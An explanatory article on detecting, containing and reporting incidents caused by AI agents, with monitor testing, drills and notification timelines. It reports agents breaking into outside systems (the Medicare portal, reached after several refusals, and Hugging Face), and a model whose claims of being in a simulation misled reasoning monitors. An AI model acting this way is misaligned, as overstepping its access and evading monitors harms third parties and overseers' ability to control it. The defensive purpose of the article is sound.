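The old version of the agent should go through the same 56 conversations first. If it repeats the promise in half its drafts, finding no such promise in the new version's drafts is strong evidence that the fix worked. But if the old version repeats it in only 1% of drafts, a single pass would have a 57% chance of showing no promises even if nobody had fixed anything.

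A company that rents its agent from a vendor can't do all of this. Parnes, in TechRadar, says the company should treat the vendor's assurance that the model is fixed as a first step, then check its own alerts against the recorded sequence of actions and review every access grant before turning the agent back on. Without the vendor's record of the agent's actions, the company can replay only what reached its own systems. That is enough to test its alerts, but not to tell whether the agent would do the same again.

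### Accepting the remaining risk

The replay gives the manager who approves the restart an estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose 500 conversations a day concern opened goods. At the upper limit of 0.5%, the agent would make 2.5 false promises a day. The monitor would miss a tenth of them, or one every four days, which would cost about $15 a day. Most managers would accept that. The record should contain the estimate and the evidence for it, the manager's name, a review date, and the result that would lead to the agent being stopped again.

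The agencies ask for a written recovery decision, a statement of the residual risk and an after-action report. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should accept that risk, for the same reason that people shouldn't dismiss alerts about their own work.

All this takes time, and staff have to handle 10,000 conversations for each day the agent is down. A moderate event that the team has traced to one line of the instructions should not need a complete rebuild. After a serious or critical event, the shop should meet all five conditions before the agent resumes the affected work, but the agent can often resume unaffected work earlier.

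### Whom to tell, and in what order

Some people can still prevent harm if they hear in time, and they should hear first.

| Who | Why they need to know | If the agent had also entered a courier's system |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed or misled | They can still avoid a loss | Customers with a false promise or a diverted parcel |
| Owners of affected systems | Only they can repair them and save their logs | The courier |
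| The model's supplier, or the operator's customers | They may have the same fault | The company that provides the model |
| Authorities | The law may require it, and they can warn others | The privacy regulator, if the agent saw addresses |
| The public | Others can learn from it, and some victims may be unknown | A statement on the shop's website |

A legal deadline can put the authorities first, and different people can send these notices at the same time. The public generally comes last because an announcement before the courier has repaired its system would point attackers to the weakness. The agencies still want operators to share appropriate details publicly as early as feasible. They also want notices to reach third parties that weren't the agent's final target, such as a company whose server the agent passed through.

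A system owner who receives a notice has to search for traces of the agent, often without having known it existed. A useful notice gives:

- what the agent did, in order, with exact times and the time zone
- the accounts, network addresses and files involved, so that the owner can find them in its logs
- what the operator has confirmed and what it only suspects
- whether the activity has stopped
- what to do at once, such as saving logs or changing keys
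- a named person who answers at night, and the time of the next update

The agencies also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the owner's responders. Whoever sends the notice should treat it like an alert and keep trying until a named person acknowledges it. Parnes advises companies that may receive such notices to make themselves easy for laboratories to find and to put notification terms in every contract with an agent vendor.

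### The Medicare breach

OpenAI failed to do most of this after one of its agents entered an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, the portal refused the agent several times before it got in. The agent read internal program files and settings, retrieved non-public data, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent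 had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or kept any access.

| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
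| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have heard | 92 |

The 84 days that Parnes and others cite run from the breach, which happened on 18 June in the United States, to the email's arrival in Australia.

OpenAI found the breach through a look-back scan, a search of stored trajectories for incidents it had missed when they happened. The scan covered billions of training and evaluation runs. It began after the revelations about Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Detection took about two-thirds of the time before the email. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach while Services Australia could do nothing about it.

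The email was reasonably informative: it described what the model had accessed and what OpenAI had found no sign of, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it arrived at 2.42 a.m. at an address where members of the public report security weaknesses, and nobody opened it until a routine sweep nearly 36 hours later. Services Australia then handled it as a possible vulnerability and waited over a weekend before starting validation. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. A phone call to a senior official would probably have prevented most of that delay. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Agreeing on a publication date would have settled that.

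Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, adding that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. Asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said that in a more recent case, real-time monitoring had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, though it is only one case, described by the company itself.

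However, slides presented at the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against reporting timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. A hurried notice may name the wrong system or cause needless alarm, and an agency that receives many mistaken notices may read later ones more slowly. The operator can avoid most of these problems by sending a short warning within a day or two that marks what is still unconfirmed, then a full account once the analysis is done.

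### Why logs have to last

A system owner who learns of a breach months later depends on logs it had no special reason to keep. Parnes writes that organisations typically delete their logs after 90 days, though this is one practitioner's estimate, not a survey finding. If Services Australia followed that practice, it would have deleted its logs from 19 June on 17 September. That was seven days after OpenAI's email, two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability, and before the prime minister's office heard.

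Other notices have taken about as long or longer. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip. According to Parnes, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025, so a victim could learn in late 2026 of an incident from almost a year earlier.

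Logs have to last at least as long as all the delays that come before somebody copies them:

retention needed ≥ delay to detection + delay to notification + time for the recipient to read, confirm and save

In the Medicare case the sum was at least 88 days, leaving at most two days of a 90-day window. A 13-month window would have covered every case above.

If each of the shop's trajectories takes up 100 kilobytes, a year of them comes to 365 gigabytes, which costs less than $10 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. But keeping them puts customers' privacy at risk. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence needs with retention schedules and data minimisation duties before an incident. The shop could keep full trajectories for 90 days and a shorter record of which account did what, when and to which system for 13 months. It would lose the text of older refund promises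 but could still tell whether an outside agent had accessed its order database. Any credible notice or alert should suspend deletion automatically, because an engineer busy stopping an agent is unlikely to remember the deletion schedule.

### What the law requires

The federal practices are voluntary. Several laws do set deadlines, mostly for the companies that develop the models:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
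|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with the other high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
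| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice interprets its "undue delay" as two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The high-risk rules cover uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July 2026, which sets a later date for AI in products already covered by safety legislation. Article 73 allows the two-part notice, since a provider can send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

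The shop's refund emails would trigger none of these duties, because a support agent that answers questions about kettles is neither a frontier model nor a high-risk system. But if the agent had sent one European customer's details to another, EU data protection law would normally have required the shop to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the mistake, unless the mistake was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

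The Medicare breach probably fell outside these laws too, even though SB 53 was already in force. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but nothing public suggests that the Medicare agent did so. These laws also direct reports to authorities, and an authority in California can't preserve the logs of a portal in Canberra.

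Australia is trying to close that gap. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that notification was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty, but ministers have promised to legislate. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027 and has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

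In the United States, a Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Even before any such law passes, operators may in effect have to follow the voluntary practices. National Law Review expects courts and insurers to use them as the benchmark for judging whether an operator behaved reasonably.

An organisation that an agent has broken into should make its own report too. Parnes points out that for the victim the event is an ordinary intrusion, and he recommends telling CISA, law enforcement and the platforms the agent abused. Australian federal police said they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

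### Sharing near-misses

None of these laws requires an operator to report the message its agent drafted to every customer but the harness blocked. Once an operator has met its legal duties, the agencies ask it to report such near-misses voluntarily through NIST and the NSA. They want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it compromised.

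Sharing reports of near-misses is most useful for rare faults. Suppose ten companies run similar agents and each has one kind of near-miss once in ten years. A company relying on its own experience will wait ten years, on average, for its first warning, and that warning may be a real incident. If all ten share their reports, each will get a warning about once a year. The disclosures of 2026 give this some support. Anthropic's break-ins and the Medicare breach were both found in searches that followed the Hugging Face attack. That attack was an incident rather than a near-miss, but a near-miss could have prompted the same searches without anyone being harmed.

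Companies that deploy agents can also contribute information. Parnes notes that a laboratory sees what its agent said and which tools it called, but only the company that deployed the agent can see what those calls did.

Lawyers have good reason to be wary of written records of near-misses. Such a record shows that the operator knew about a weakness, and a claimant can use it if the same weakness later hurts somebody. National Law Review expects the agencies' definitions to appear in insurance questionnaires and in demands for documents during lawsuits. It notes that the practices do not cover legal privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers from disclosure, and recommends putting investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. According to the slides from NIST's workshop, a badly designed sharing scheme can also trigger formal reporting duties by accident.

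This exposure is a reason for legislators to protect those who report. HeadTopics says that Australia's planned law is expected to shield companies from some penalties if they report in time. Until such protection exists, an operator's engineers can send the timeline to whoever needs it, while its lawyers keep their analysis of liability private. Routing everything through lawyers would protect the company but could easily cause another delay like the 29 days that OpenAI lost.

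Confidentiality is easier to deal with. A full account of a near-miss may contain customers' messages or describe a weakness that can still be exploited. Eurasia Review proposes confidential technical reports for regulators and affected operators, and public summaries of the scope, consequences and remedies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a private channel where developers share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it takes no part in mandatory reporting. A private channel makes companies more willing to share information, but it doesn't inform the shop or its customers.

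The hardest objection to answer is that the reports can't be compared. One company may call an event a safety anomaly, another a cyber incident and a third a research artefact. Parnes counts roughly 30 cases disclosed by four laboratories between July and October 2026, but more than 80 in his own tally from their reports and other documented instances. Much of such a gap can come from different ways of deciding what counts as one case. A company that searches its records carefully will also report more near-misses than one that doesn't look, so ranking companies by their number of reports would make the careful one look worse.

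A common form would help with part of this. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond them, the evidence, how the operator detected and contained it, the effect on others, and the conditions for resuming. The form should separate what the agent did from guesses about what it intended. It should also record how many trajectories were searched and how, so that the numbers can be compared, since an agent with five near-misses in a thousand trajectories is very different from one with five in a billion. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain and to set up a community for exchanging lessons. A small operator probably won't spend more than an hour on a form for an event in which nothing went wrong.

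## Testing the path before it is needed

An operator can test its escalation path before a near-miss exposes a fault, such as alerts going to someone who has left the organisation. It can start with checks that take a few minutes.

### Contacts and stop switches

The easiest test is to use each part once. Somebody at the shop sends a test alert to everyone on the rota and sees who acknowledges it. In a quiet hour, the engineer pauses the agent for five minutes, which delays about 35 emails at most, and confirms in the email provider's log that nothing went out. She then tests her fallback for a failed pause by revoking the agent's credentials and issuing new ones.

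SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies when they last changed every credential "for real rather than on paper". It also suggests picking a random service account (one that software uses) and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach. If the shop needs two days to find this out about its agent, it will struggle to confirm that it has cut off all the agent's access. The shop should repeat these checks after every change to the harness, and can automate some of them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI included regular automated security testing in its plans.

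These checks show that the parts worked on a particular day, but not that anyone would decide to use them. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, an incident response firm. Although 99% of the organisations had a formal plan, 73% of the leaders said they would not be fully ready to carry it out. That figure may overstate the problem, because Sygnia sells help with it and "not fully ready" is easy to admit. But 90% also expected to struggle to coordinate the people involved, which testing a switch won't help with.

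### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one together. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute role-play in which a fictional AI system fails in a high-stakes setting.

The scenario for the shop's exercise might begin at two on a Sunday morning, when a tripwire in the accounts mailbox has stopped the agent and the manager is on a flight. Ten minutes in, the person running the exercise adds that a courier has phoned about strange requests from the shop's account. The engineer says she would revoke the agent's credentials. When asked what else uses that account, she realises that this would also stop order confirmations. The exercise takes five people an hour each, and it is much better to discover this problem then than during an incident.

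The exercise is a poor test of speed because players can say "I would phone the lawyer" in three seconds and assume that the lawyer answers. The players also know from the start that something is wrong, which is often the hardest thing for an engineer on duty to decide.

Including outsiders makes the exercise more useful, because handovers between organisations often go wrong. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion article, gives the example of a security team that detects a stolen credential. The analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the notice to a partner lacks the evidence needed to act. The article recommends making a specific correction for each such delay and giving somebody responsibility for it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes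 two exercises with industry, government and international participants, and CISA plans to use their lessons in a playbook for collaboration. The shop should invite the company that supplies its model. SANS adds a case, easy to imagine after the Medicare breach, in which a vendor's internal test breaks into a customer's systems and the customer has to work out whom to call, what to ask for and what it owes its own customers.

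### Planting harmless anomalies

To measure detection, the shop can plant anomalies and see whether the monitor catches them:

1. A tester writes a conversation with an invented customer, whose address the shop controls, and a draft reply that promises a refund on an opened kettle.
2. The tester records it in a list that neither the monitor nor the engineer can see.
3. The conversation enters the monitor's queue among real ones.
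4. The system notes when the monitor flags it, when the engineer acknowledges the alert and when she contains the fault.
5. The tester tells her it was a test only after she has decided what to do, and steps in earlier if she is about to halt service to real customers.

Suppose the monitor catches all 50 planted conversations. If its true miss rate for such conversations is *m*, the chance of a perfect score is

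(1 − *m*)⁵⁰

This falls to 5% when *m* is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, then, the monitor could still be missing about 6% of such anomalies, or about 12 on a day with 200 wrong refund promises.

| Planted | Missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Planting 300 conversations is practical if only the monitor reads them. Reading even 50 would take the engineer five hours and teach her to expect tests. One a week is enough for her, although at that rate 50 would take almost a year.

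The calculation also assumes that the planted anomalies are a random sample of the real ones, which they never are. Fifty rewordings of one refund promise are closer to a single test than to fifty, and they don't test whether the monitor would notice the agent opening the accounts mailbox. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that gave mixed signals about whether they were real and had no solution within their scope. Anthropic had tested the models extensively before release, but never with an exercise of that sort.

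Anthropic later ran the stored incidents through its newer monitors. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled them too. The shop should therefore plant some drafts that contain a plausible excuse, such as "the customer resealed the box, so it counts as unopened".

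Tests should plant at least one anomaly on every route that messages can take. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled some of Anthropic's safety classifiers for all traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there without those classifiers. The setting also turned off logging, so finding flagged traffic later meant going back to the raw transcripts. A test on the contractors' route could have exposed the fault on the first day, while tests on the ordinary route would have passed throughout.

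In a harder and more expensive version of the test, skilled people try to defeat the monitor. The federal agencies also recommend using AI systems for this, but only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA. Such testers look for the monitor's weakest points, so their success rate would overstate how often it misses ordinary faults. If they fail, a better team might still succeed, or the same team might with another month.

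### Unannounced drills

A drill runs the whole path when nobody on duty expects it, such as at three in the morning on a public holiday. It can reveal a silenced phone, an expired password or a backup responder who assumed somebody else had answered. One manager should know about the drill and be able to end it. Notices meant for outside parties should go instead to a colleague who plays their part.

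Drills disrupt sleep and strain goodwill, so a small operator might hold four or five a year, which is too few to establish that the path is reliable. Even if staff acknowledge the alert in time in all five, their true failure rate could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as before. A failed drill is more informative because it reveals something the operator can fix.

Many of the faults are organisational. After assessing the defences of two organisations, CISA concluded that processes, communication and structure affect whether a breach is caught early about as much as tools do, ExecutiveGov reports. It advised organisations to remove administrative friction that slows detection and response. Participants should also agree beforehand on what counts as passing because, as FedScoop points out, one team may count an alert as a success while another also requires investigation and containment.

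### Outside audits

People who design an escalation path tend to test it against failures they have already thought of. The agencies therefore want operators to have independent auditors assess their controls, monitoring and detection. An independent audit is usually the most expensive test.

How much an auditor finds depends heavily on the terms of the audit. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They produced 91 pages, mostly on how the agents had worked together. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the first warning signs well before that week and describes further activity by the agents on 19 July. The audit could explain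 the attack in detail, but why earlier signs had not led anyone to stop the tests was outside the period it covered.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. The agreement helped before the investigation began, because Anthropic found a fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR.

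An auditor still depends on the records the operator kept, and the findings can go out of date when the model changes. For the shop, a couple of days with a consultant may be enough, as long as the consultant rather than the shop chooses which conversations to read.

### Anthropic's look-back scan

Anthropic's search of its own records is the best-documented look-back scan so far, and it took several attempts. In July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic scanned that set in August and found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

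Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training tasks and subordinate agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Anthropic says it already knew about all four, though The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that the large scan uncovered them.

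Finding four known incidents out of four is encouraging but weak evidence. A scan that misses half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these cases looked like when it designed the search. It could have learned more by planting a few hundred invented incidents among the 481 million transcripts and counting how many the scan found. The result, as worded, also doesn't rule out less severe cases, and Anthropic found one on 28 September, the false murder tip.

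A look-back scan can't prevent the incidents it finds, because they have already happened. The package registry's own security systems removed the malicious package about an hour after Mythos 5 published it, long before Anthropic began looking. But an operator can use the scan's results to work out whom to notify and which controls to repair before the next run.

Searching on this scale is also expensive, and The Next Web notes that almost no other developer could do it. It also notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. This gives companies that would rather not report incidents a reason not to search for them.

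### The delays of 2026

Dates alone give a rough picture of where the time went:

| Incident | Began | First detected | By whom | Affected party told | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 15 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Notification, at least 5 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | 10 September | Probably detection, up to 54 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 7 October | Detection, 72 days |
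| Anthropic's July disclosures | April, for the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic | 27 July, for two of three organisations | Detection, 85 to 114 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic | No date published | Detection, 6 to 8 months |
| Google | May | No date published | Not stated | No date published | Unclear; about 4 months to confirmation |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", largely with its own AI. The exact date is uncertain. OpenAI dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* cites a count of 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That much activity was easier to notice than one form on a police website.

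OpenAI took longer to recognise its own agents. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The whole nine days were a delay in detection for OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face's longest delay was the wait to learn who was responsible.

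In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, but the date it found the breach isn't public. Its scan began after the Hugging Face revelations in mid-July, so it may have found the breach weeks earlier. In that case, notification would have been the longer delay. For Google, the only figure comes from Parnes in TechRadar, and it doesn't separate the time before anyone noticed from the time spent investigating.

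Detection was the longest delay in most rows of the table, but the incidents are a biased sample. The table omits incidents that nobody has found yet, which probably include some of the slowest to detect. A breach in September 2026 that takes 200 days to find won't appear until spring 2027. The Next Web also mentions researchers who say that OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites that the company has not disclosed. But monitors may catch many other incidents within minutes, and companies have less reason to publish those.

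Most of the long delays also reflect when a company decided to search. Anthropic began its review in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, so the delay for an April break-in was about three months however well the search worked. The same search in May would have produced a much shorter delay. These delays, like counts of near-miss reports, can't be used to rank the laboratories.

### Measures to keep

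The shop can avoid some of this bias in its own figures by counting every alert and every planted anomaly as well as incidents that somebody happened to notice. A few measures are enough:

| Measure | How staff could game it | What to keep beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Median and worst delay at each step | Start the clock at the alert, or leave out an "exceptional" case | The time of the first wrong email, and a list of exclusions |
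| Share of alerts answered in time | Acknowledge without reading, or assign a lower severity with a longer deadline | Time to a decision, and the number of alerts at each level |
| Share of dismissed alerts later reopened | Never reread a dismissal | How many dismissals somebody reread |
| Share of planted anomalies caught | Plant easy ones, or adjust the monitor to the test set | The kinds planted, including new ones each time |

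Measuring how quickly people acknowledge alerts requires both the median and the worst case. If an engineer acknowledges nine alerts in five minutes each, but the tenth waits 63 hours over a weekend, the median is five minutes even though most of the harm may come from the tenth. The average is 6.4 hours, which is far from all ten actual times.

These figures can mislead even when staff are honest. If a manager praises a high share of alerts answered in time, tired engineers will acknowledge alerts before reading them. The team can also improve its figures by making the monitor less sensitive, because fewer alerts are easier to answer. Somebody outside the team should therefore choose the planted anomalies and calculate the results, and managers should be wary of tying bonuses to those results.

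The share of reopened dismissals is especially easy to misread, because zero could mean that every dismissal was right or that nobody checked. If the shop rereads a tenth of its 12 or so dismissals a day, it rereads about 36 a month. Even if it finds no mistakes in those 36, up to 8% of all dismissals could be wrong.
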